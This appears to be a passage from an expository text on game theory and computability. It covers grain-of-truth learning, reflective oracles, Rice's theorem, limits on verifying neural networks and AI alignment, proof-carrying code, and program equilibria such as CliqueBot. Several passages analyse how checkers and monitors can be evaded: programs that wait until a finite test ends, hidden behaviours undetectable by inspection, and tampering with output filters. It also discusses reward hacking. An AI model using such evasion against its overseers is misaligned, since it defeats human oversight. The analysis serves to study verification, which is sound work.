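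A calculation shows why even a tiny grain is enough. Suppose Rose follows a deterministic strategy to which Bill gave a prior probability of one in a million. The probability his beliefs assign to all her moves so far can never fall below one in a million, because her true strategy alone contributes that much. But each time she makes a move that he thought had at most a 50% chance, that probability at least halves. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so she can surprise him in this way at most nineteen times, however long they play.

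Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider a set of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The set includes a strategy that never defects first. A player who expects a strategy from this set has a best response that is also in the set, so two such players each have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set, and the players may no longer have a grain of truth.

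Each player learns the other's policy directly from moves, without having to find out what the other wants. Wyeth and colleagues point out that knowing another player's payoffs would not be useful in this setting, because players don't assume that the others' strategies are optimal.

Players also typically don't learn to predict behaviour in situations that never arise, as Leike and colleagues note about their own learning agents. If Bill and Rose have settled into mutual defection, each can predict the other's next move perfectly, but Rose may still be wrong about what Bill would do if she cooperated.

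### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

The theorem doesn't show where suitable beliefs would come from. Each player's beliefs determine how that player acts, and the other player's beliefs must already allow for those actions.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows how natural beliefs can fail this requirement. Suppose Bill wants to match Rose's choice and Rose wants to differ from his. Each thinks the other is tossing a biased coin, and each starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After ten rounds, Rose has played heads six times and Bill four times. Bill now expects heads from Rose with probability 7/12, so he plays heads for certain. Rose expects heads from Bill with probability 5/12, so she also plays heads for certain. Both predictions are far from the true probability of 1. More data of the same kind won't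 help, because neither player is tossing a coin.

Richer beliefs run into a similar problem. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition he calls neutrality, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Wyeth and colleagues express the conflict as four conditions on the set of strategies that the players use and expect from each other:

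| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions. |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set. |
| Purity | For every randomising strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that picks only moves to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. |
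| Consistency | Each player always has a response in the set that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. |

No set can satisfy all four in games where no action is weakly dominant and a player cannot guarantee the minimax payoff by sticking to one definite action. Matching pennies is such a game, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is not, because defection is dominant.

In matching pennies, the conflict arises whatever strategy Bill uses. By purity, the set contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves to which Bill's strategy gives a probability above $\varepsilon$. By caution and symmetry, Rose might use a strategy that always plays the opposite of that deterministic one. If Bill learns to predict her, he knows her next move almost for certain. But in every round his strategy still has a probability above $\varepsilon$ of making the losing move, so it isn't nearly optimal for a small enough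 margin of error. This is the diagonal argument again. The proof depends on purity and the closure condition, which together put Rose's contrary strategy among those that Bill must be able to learn.

That may be too much to demand of Bill. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that for behaviour to converge to equilibrium, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible play. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. That seems right for coordination, where being predictable doesn't hurt a player, but it is less reassuring for matching pennies, where each player has a motive to be unpredictable.

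### Small uncertainty about payoffs

Foster and Young proved an impossibility result that doesn't restrict the players' prior beliefs or how they learn from the moves they see. In their illustration, the players win snacks instead of dollars. If both coins show heads, Rose buys Bill an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If he shows heads and she shows tails, he buys her a coke, and if he shows tails and she shows heads, he buys her a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

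The players can't both predict well while both choose definite moves, so at least one of them must randomise. Suppose it is Rose, and the moves so far lead her to predict heads from Bill with probability 0.127. She is willing to randomise only if her utilities $u$ satisfy

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

If her utilities were drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Different histories may lead to different predictions, but there are only finitely many histories after any number of rounds, so the probability that she is indifferent in any round is still zero. The same is true of Bill, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

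Foster and Young credit James Jordan with using this kind of argument first, for players who care only about the current round. The argument is harder to make for players who plan ahead, since they might make predictable moves as part of a longer plan. Foster and Young's proof supposes that both players predict well over a long stretch of rounds. The game is close to zero-sum, and each player can guarantee roughly zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect to gain much from the rest of the game. If one player favoured a move too heavily, the other would predict it and could gain more than that. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, so each must be indifferent between playing one move throughout and playing the other. Again, this indifference holds only for a set of payoffs with total probability zero.

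The full theorem covers finite two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before play starts, each payoff shifts by a small random amount between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, and only the player who receives that payoff learns its new value. If $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young write in their abstract that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

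The proof assumes that forecasts depend only on the public record of play, so that there are countably many possible forecasts but a continuum of possible payoffs. It also assumes that players maximise exactly, and so never randomise between two actions if one is worth even a billionth of a cent more. Relaxing the second assumption makes a large difference. In matching pennies for a dollar with $\lambda = 0.02$, suppose both players toss fair coins. Each predicts the other's probabilities perfectly, and neither could gain more than a cent a round by doing anything else. The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on players who would give up a cent to avoid being predictable.

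An outside observer may also see a pattern that the players don't. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose actions as often as in the past, and makes the best reply. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the players' actions converge to the equilibrium probabilities, but the players may never learn to predict each other.

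### Oracles that randomise

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, allow players to reason about each other without contradiction. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number $p$, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

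The oracle's freedom to answer at random solves matching pennies. Suppose Bill's program asks the oracle whether Rose's plays heads with probability above one half, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Rose's program asks the same about Bill's, but plays tails on a yes and heads on a no. If Rose's program played heads more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes to Bill's program, which would always play heads. The oracle would then always answer yes to Rose's program, which would always play tails, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that Rose's program played heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. So both programs must play heads exactly half the time, which is when the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. A program that asks about its own move and does the opposite, like the one that defeated the predictor, also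 makes each move half the time, and the oracle isn't wrong about it.

A program can find another program's probabilities by querying the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the answer to within about a thousandth. The program never has to run the other one, so the regress doesn't start. The oracle also assigns output probabilities to programs that may never stop, so every program defines a complete strategy. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5.

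Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. It contains every strategy that a program can follow with the oracle's help, including all ordinary computable ones. Since it is possible to list all programs, a player can give each of them a positive prior probability. A program with the oracle can make predictions from that prior, and it can also find the best response. To compare moves worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

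$$\frac{V_1 - V_2 + 1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time. For values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the player takes the first move. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either move is equally good. The best response is therefore in the set too, and players of this kind give each other's strategies a positive probability from the start.

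The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to repeated games if every player knows the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof and showed that the players don't need to know this. They used the same construction to define an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other, who wants to differ, always plays heads. Each strongly believes that if it ever departs from its routine, it will get nothing from then on. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by playing tails, tails, heads, but this belief keeps it from trying.

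Thompson sampling avoids this trap by adding exploration. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighting each by its current probability, acts optimally for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this over the right set of hypotheses, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for any computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that other agents exist.

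These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they don't satisfy all of the theorems' assumptions. The set of strategies violates Nachbar's purity condition. It contains a randomising strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program in the list and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere in the list, and at that step it makes a move that the randomising strategy never makes. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the construction doesn't allow payoffs to shift by arbitrary real numbers. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle can also influence players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

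Giving up arbitrary real payoffs seems a minor loss, since no physical agent stores a utility to infinitely many decimal places. The assumption that everyone consults the same oracle is much harder to justify. Suppose Bill and Rose both want their coins to match. An oracle can consistently predict heads for both, or tails for both. If Bill's oracle predicts heads and Rose's predicts tails, he plays heads, she plays tails, and each is wrong about the other, although each oracle is consistent by itself. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the shared-oracle assumption is critical and hard to defend, but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within a single mind.

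### What limit-computable means

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A function $f$ is limit-computable if there is a program $\phi$ whose successive guesses approach the right value:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \phi(x, k) = f(x)$$

The definition doesn't require any way of telling how close the current guess is. For example, to guess whether a program ever stops, we can run it and report "no" until it stops, then "yes" from then on. The report changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program. But someone who reads "no" after a billion steps can't tell whether it is final. No method can settle the question for all programs, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to other questions about what programs do.

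The oracle's construction works in a similar way. At stage $k$, a search fills in answers to the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$, runs the relevant programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists. The answer to each question eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has. At stage 10, there are already about $10^{30}$ possible tables of answers to the ten questions, although the search rules out many of them early.

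Leike and colleagues hope that such approximations will lead to practical methods. But a program with a deadline has to stop searching and use the table it has. If Bill's program stops after a thousand steps and Rose's after a million, they may be using different tables, and hers has time to reproduce his entire calculation. If his program is deterministic, she wins every round. If it tosses coins of its own, she can still try to work out the probabilities, and she gains whenever they differ from one half.

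## Deciding what a program aims at by reading its code

Suppose Bill has the complete text of Rose's program, has as much time as he wants to study it, and wants to know whether it will ever defect. His own program is not involved, so he doesn't have to consider how hers would analyze it. If hers is DefectBot, he can tell at a glance, but no method gives the right answer for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

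The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, using the same diagonal argument that rules out a universal predictor. If some program $H$ could do it, someone could write a program $P$ that runs $H$ on $P$'s own code and then does the opposite, running forever if $H$ outputs that $P$ will stop and stopping if $H$ outputs that it won't.

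To carry this over to defection, take any machine $M$ and any input $w$, and write the following program for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Count the characters in the opponent's program, and call the number $n$.
2. Run $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps.
3. If $M$ has stopped by then, defect. Otherwise, cooperate.

If $M$ never stops on $w$, this program cooperates with everyone. If $M$ stops after 5,000 steps, the program cooperates with every opponent shorter than 5,000 characters and defects against all the others. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it ever defects would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

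The difficult programs can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In a version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program checks every such number up to the length of its opponent's text, defects if it finds an exception, and otherwise cooperates. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ without finding an exception, so the program cooperates with every opponent up to that length. But nobody can prove that it never defects without proving the conjecture.

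Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property, and some program $q$ has it. Write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that ever finishes, does whatever $q$ does. The new program has the property exactly when $M$ stops. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

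Bill can run a program against every possible opponent in turn, a few steps at a time, and will eventually catch it if it defects. But no procedure can eventually clear every program that never defects without also clearing some that do. For any checker that never clears a defecting program, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that the checker can't clear. This program searches for evidence that would make the checker clear it, and defects if it finds any. Clearing it would therefore be a mistake, so the checker never does, the search never succeeds, and the program never defects. Such programs needn't be much longer than the checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle needed fewer than 950 additional characters.

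### What the theorems leave open

These theorems apply to procedures that must answer correctly for every program. A reader can still answer "yes", "no" or "I can't tell", and one who is never wrong and seldom unsure may be good enough. Melo, Máximo and colleagues stress in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that the result holds for an arbitrary AI system, and that designers can still build systems from parts whose properties they have proved.

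Programs are often easy to judge if nobody designed them to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% ever performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed up to 30% of those that did, but a test of 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidental violations but not deliberate ones, since someone who knows the length of the test can write a program that waits until it is over.

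Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text. We can easily check whether a program contains the instruction "defect", and a program without that instruction can't defect. But this check will reject some harmless programs, including ones that contain the instruction but never reach it.

### Whether a goal is a property of behaviour

Whether Rice's theorem applies to goals depends on whether a goal is defined by a program's input-output behaviour or by how the program computes it. DefectBot defects against everyone. Another program might store the four payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, work out the better reply to each of the opponent's possible moves, and play that reply if it is the same in both cases. Defection is the better reply in both, so this program also defects against everyone. The two programs have identical input-output behaviour, but only the second compares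 payoffs.

If a goal is whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, the two programs have the same goal. Having a particular goal is then a property of behaviour, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for detecting it. But if a goal is something that a program uses in its calculations, only the second program has one, because DefectBot contains no payoffs. A reader can confirm that the second program uses its payoffs by editing them. It switches to cooperation if the payoff for defecting on a cooperator drops from 3 to 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector rises from −1 to 1.

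On this second view Rice's theorem no longer applies directly, but the difficulty remains. The code might contain a table of payoffs that the program never uses, so the reader has to find out whether it does. If the program is written to use the table only after running $M$ on $w$, deciding whether it ever uses the table means solving the halting problem again. For some programs, though not all, reading the code can still distinguish goals that fit the same behaviour equally well, which watching the program cannot do.

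Correctly identifying a program's goal may also not be enough to predict what it will do. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, distinguishes an agent's intentions, its actions, and the consequences of those actions, and argues that proposals for safe design often confuse the three. A program that aims at mutual cooperation will still defect if an arithmetic error makes defection look better.

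### Programs with a time limit

Real programs have deadlines and run on machines with finite memory. If Rose's program must move within $T$ steps, Bill can find out what it does on a given input by running it for $T$ steps, so the question is decidable. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, including one that reads the code instead, can be both always right and always much faster than running the program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes before the deadline, its verdict is wrong. A small experiment tested eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every time limit.

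That is the difficulty of checking a single input, and Bill also has to consider every input on which the program might defect. Suppose Rose's program receives 300 bits, each recording a yes-or-no fact about the situation, and always answers within a second. It has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible inputs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them each second would need more than $10^{64}$ years to test them all.

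Reading the code may make this much easier. If Bill sees that the program ignores all but ten of the bits, 1,024 tests are enough. But suppose the program contains a list of 1,200 rules, such as "bit 3 is on, or bit 17 is off, or bit 204 is on", and defects only if the input satisfies all of them. Each rule is easy to satisfy by itself, but satisfying one may violate another. To learn whether the program ever defects, Bill has to determine whether any of the $2^{300}$ settings of the bits satisfies every rule.

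If the program defects on some input, Rose can prove it by showing him that input, which he can test in a second, but if it never defects, she may have nothing similarly short to show him. The question "does this program never defect?" belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. It is coNP-complete, which means every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method that worked for all such programs would therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

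Like the halting problem, coNP-completeness describes the worst case. SAT solvers, the software for problems of this kind, often handle lists of rules with many more than 300 variables, because lists from practical tasks tend to have structure that the solvers can exploit. But someone who wants to keep Bill from finding out can choose a list without such structure. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient inspection can detect certain hidden behaviours.

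### Neural networks

It is simple to turn the list of rules into a neural network. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs, with weights, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation is called ReLU. For bits $x$, $y$ and $z$, such units can calculate

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y - z),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the bits is on and 0 if none is. Replacing $x$ with $1 - x$ handles rules that require a bit to be off. If $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the results for $k$ rules, then $\max(0,\; c_1 + \dots + c_k - (k-1))$ is 1 only if the input satisfies them all. So for inputs made of zeros and ones, it is just as hard to tell whether a network's output ever reaches 1 as it is to solve Bill's problem.

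*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys such results and cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the counterpart of coNP in which "yes" answers have short proofs, such as an input that makes the network misbehave. Each unit in such a network is either on or off for any given input. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy, but 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns.

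Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can be much harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified type in which each attention step selects exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether two of these transformers always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with their size. This difficulty is proved, unlike that of coNP problems, which depends on an unproved conjecture. The inputs can be texts of any length, so it's impossible to check them all one by one.

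The simplified model differs from working language models, which blend information from many positions and calculate with limited precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* mentions a later proof that verification is undecidable for transformers that blend positions in this way, but only if their numbers can have any finite number of digits. It leaves the succinctness of fixed-precision versions to future work. Verification tools for feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, have improved substantially and are compared in an annual contest, but they still largely cannot verify transformers.

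A network that is easy to run once can be hard to analyse when it runs in a loop. Melo and colleagues point out that a single pass through a feed-forward network always ends, but a language model that keeps acting on its own output may never stop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that networks only four units wide become Turing-complete when applied repeatedly, so they can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then applies to the idealised network. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so checking them all is possible in principle, but a single megabyte already allows $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ states.

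### Claims that alignment is unverifiable

Several writers have used these theorems to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its designers or users intend. Jilk proved in 2016 that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always follows a given set of rules. He added that this doesn't rule out a manual proof for a particular agent, but the work would be heavy because someone would have to repeat the proof after every change to the code. Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Rice's theorem and unverifiability among the results that rule out a complete guarantee of security. According to Großmann, Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026) shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete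 systems. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, which leave open how hard any restricted system is to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a system can't be both truly general and certifiably safe in a lasting way, and that neither finite hardware nor more supervisors would change this. Some steps in the argument hold, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

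His use of Rice's theorem is correct for a verifier that must handle every program. He then turns to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. It follows that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given system, but the program somebody wants to use may not be one of them.

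Gumbau Mezquita's argument about finite hardware uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. He concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite machines, but the theorem excludes only a method that works for every sentence. Many individual sentences have short proofs that cover machines of every size, just as a single proof can show that a sorting program works for lists of any length. He also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, checking some properties of a single finite system must take exponential time. That assumption excludes only polynomial-time methods, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

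The most serious problem is in the part about practical verification, where Gumbau Mezquita falsely claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time must base its verdict entirely on a system's behaviour for a finite set of inputs. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "return cooperate" knows what it does on infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. His argument is a fair criticism of testing, though. He calls a verifier that does rely only on a finite set of inputs "bounded", and he constructs a system that passes its check but behaves badly on all other inputs.

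This mistake also undermines his argument about supervisors. He holds that a supervisor must be at least as general as the system it supervises, because a weaker one would monitor only part of the system's behaviour. A supervisor that general, he argues, would need a supervisor of its own. But a very simple program can check a long proof from a much more capable one, so the chain of supervisors can end with a simple checker.

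Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for some forms of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve a safety property. His proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, seems sound. He infers from it that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. But suppose a trading program rewrites its pricing method every night and can't rewrite its last line, which reduces any offer above $100 to $100. Its behaviour may change every day, yet there is a short proof that it will never offer more than $100. He accepts elsewhere that designers can avoid the undecidability result by restricting how a system may change itself, though this makes the system somewhat less able to improve.

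*The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a similarly broad conclusion from a specially constructed system. The system contains a hidden trap that takes a lot of resources to detect and that alignment can't remove without reducing the system's capabilities. Such a trap may be a danger when an adversary builds the system, but the paper doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

### The cost of agreeing on objectives

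So far, the property to check has been given in advance. If several people and AI systems have to agree on what counts as acceptable, they also need to communicate. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI 2026) calculates how much communication this can take.

In his model, $N$ agents consider $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true, and each has private information. They take turns announcing the score they expect, and each updates its beliefs after hearing the others. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \delta$.

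Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication. Twice as many objectives double this bound, and twice as many agents quadruple it, as the number of pairs that must agree also grows roughly with the square of $N$. Greater precision is cheap by comparison, since going from a tolerance of 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound.

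A stronger bound applies when each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first work towards a common starting point in a particular way. If their initial beliefs are a distance $\nu$ apart and there are $D$ possible states, the bound becomes

$$M N^2 \left[ D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon) \right].$$

The number of states can make this enormous. If each state is one of the 300-bit inputs from earlier, $D$ is $2^{300}$.

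Both bounds hold even for agents with unlimited computing power who report their expectations honestly. But they describe the worst case, and the general bound grows only linearly with the number of objectives and roughly quadratically with the number of agents. For any reasonable precision, it therefore becomes unmanageable only with very many objectives or agents. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. That advice seems sensible even if real cases are far from the worst case.

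His claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" is harder to accept. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was for. The supporting proof concerns agents that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. In its example, two agents differ only slightly, so they need at least about $1/\nu$ samples, a number that can grow exponentially with $D$. This shows that sampling can miss rare states, but not that a system will come to exploit them. Agreement in this model also isn't the same as detecting a goal, since two agents can agree on how good an outcome would be even if one of them doesn't intend to bring it about.

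### Programs built to be checked

Most of these results concern a reader who has to judge every program he is given, but often the reader can reject a program without working out what it does. If Rose wants Bill to trust her program, she has a reason to write one he can understand, and he can treat any other program as untrustworthy. He then doesn't have to solve the halting problem, or even the 300-bit problem. The program that does the opposite of the checker's verdict is no longer a threat either, because he rejects it.

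Existing systems already work like this. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is an operating system component that accepts an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. Such caution also means rejecting some safe programs, and he measured how often this happens on models with only a few states. The simplest check, which accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, never accepted an unsafe model. But it accepted only 72% of the safe models with three states and 47% of those with five.

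A cleverer checker would accept more, but finding proofs is hard work. George Necula and Peter Lee's idea of proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, moves that work to the program's author, who usually knows why the program is safe. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety rule, for example that no offer may exceed $100.
2. The author sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
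3. The recipient's checker reads the program and works out the exact statement that must be true for the program to obey the rule.
4. The checker goes through the proof line by line to see whether it establishes that statement, and the recipient runs the program only if it does.

For the trading program, the statement to prove is that the last line leaves the price at $100 or less, whatever price the pricing method returns. The proof is that the last line changes any price above $100 to $100 and leaves any other price the same. This works even if the pricing method is a neural network with billions of weights, because the proof depends only on what happens to the method's output. The proof does require that nothing in the program can bypass the last line.

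The recipient doesn't have to trust the author. If someone changes the program in a way that matters for safety, the checker derives a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. Checking takes roughly as long as reading the proof, however long the author spent finding it. For a program with loops, the author might have to find a condition that stays true on every pass, which no algorithm can do in general. The checker only has to confirm that each pass preserves it.

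Proof-carrying code is still limited by the theorems. Some safe programs have no proof, and others have proofs too long to be of use. Someone also has to write the rule, which is easy for a limit on offers but hard for "act in Bill's interest". A program that obeys the limit may still have a goal that Bill would object to. Bill gets a guarantee about only part of the program's conduct, but that is often all he needs for a single transaction.

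Melo and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for networks. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the network and the judge both always finish, the combined system never produces an output the judge would reject. Jilk had described such a filter in 2016. He pointed out that the filter doesn't have to change when the agent learns, but that its rules must also prohibit tampering with the filter. He also warned that some kinds of good behaviour may have no computable description that excludes all bad behaviour. Neither proposal defines a good judge, which is the hardest part.

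Recent attempts to prove properties of language models show how much can depend on a proof's assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops machine-checked certificates for several properties of such systems. One covers how sensitive a model's internal representation of a text is to small edits. Its proof is sound but requires a certain inequality to hold for that text. In tests, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, the kind of input an opponent would choose.

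## Cooperation by matching or simulating the other program

Proof-carrying code helps Bill decide whether to accept a program that Rose has written. If both of them submit programs that can read each other, each program can also make its move depend on the other. The simplest way is for a program to compare the other's text with its own, which doesn't require analyzing what the other program does.

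### Program games

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player $i$ has a payoff function $u_i$. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. Bill's program $P_1$ receives the text of Rose's program $P_2$ and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, and hers does the same with his. Their expected payoffs are

$$U_i(P_1, P_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_i\big(P_1(P_2),\; P_2(P_1)\big)\big]$$

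The pair is a program equilibrium if $U_1(P_1', P_2) \le U_1(P_1, P_2)$ for every other program $P_1'$ that Bill could submit, and the same holds for Rose.

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 separately described a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, and Ariel Rubinstein discussed such programs in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the concept and defined it formally. Accounts differ slightly on who was first. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard, while Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, starts with McAfee.

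Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always finish, because a program that never produced an action would leave the payoffs undefined. Anyone who submits an invalid program gets a large penalty.

### Cooperating with copies

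The program that McAfee and Howard described is now often called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bill and Rose both submit it, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's CliqueBot defects, and nobody can get more than 0 against a defector. Either of them would lose at least 2 by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz points out that such programs give a precise meaning to promises like "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

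CliqueBot's weakness is that both players have to submit exactly the same text. Suppose Rose adds the comment "written by Rose", which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The texts now differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0. Bill and Rose could agree to ignore comments, spacing and variable names, which would handle the most trivial differences, but by Rice's theorem no method of comparison can recognise every program that behaves in a given way. If two communities each wrote their own version of CliqueBot, members of one would defect against members of the other, even though each community cooperated internally.

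### What text matching can sustain

Text matching can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. A combination of payoffs is feasible here if the players can produce it by independently choosing probabilities for their actions. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, since Rose can always defect and Bill's best response is then to defect too. Tennenholtz proves that the possible payoffs in program equilibria are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least their minimax payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

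The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot, which all the players submit. It contains a target strategy for each player and, for each player, a list of the strategies with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. It then works as follows:

1. Compare the text of every other player's program with this one.
2. If some player's text differs, play this player's part in the punishment of that player.
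3. If all the texts match, play this player's part in the target.

A player who deviates alone gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the target payoff. In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player could switch to a program that ignores its input and plays the safest strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program is DefectBot.

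The theorem allows a wide range of outcomes. In the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If Bill cooperates with probability $b$ and Rose with probability $r$, he gets $3r - b$ and she gets $3b - r$. Every row of this table is the result of some program equilibrium:

| Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates | Bill's payoff | Rose's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
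| always | half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| always | a third of the time | 0 | 2.67 |
| half the time | half the time | 1 | 1 |
| never | never | 0 | 0 |

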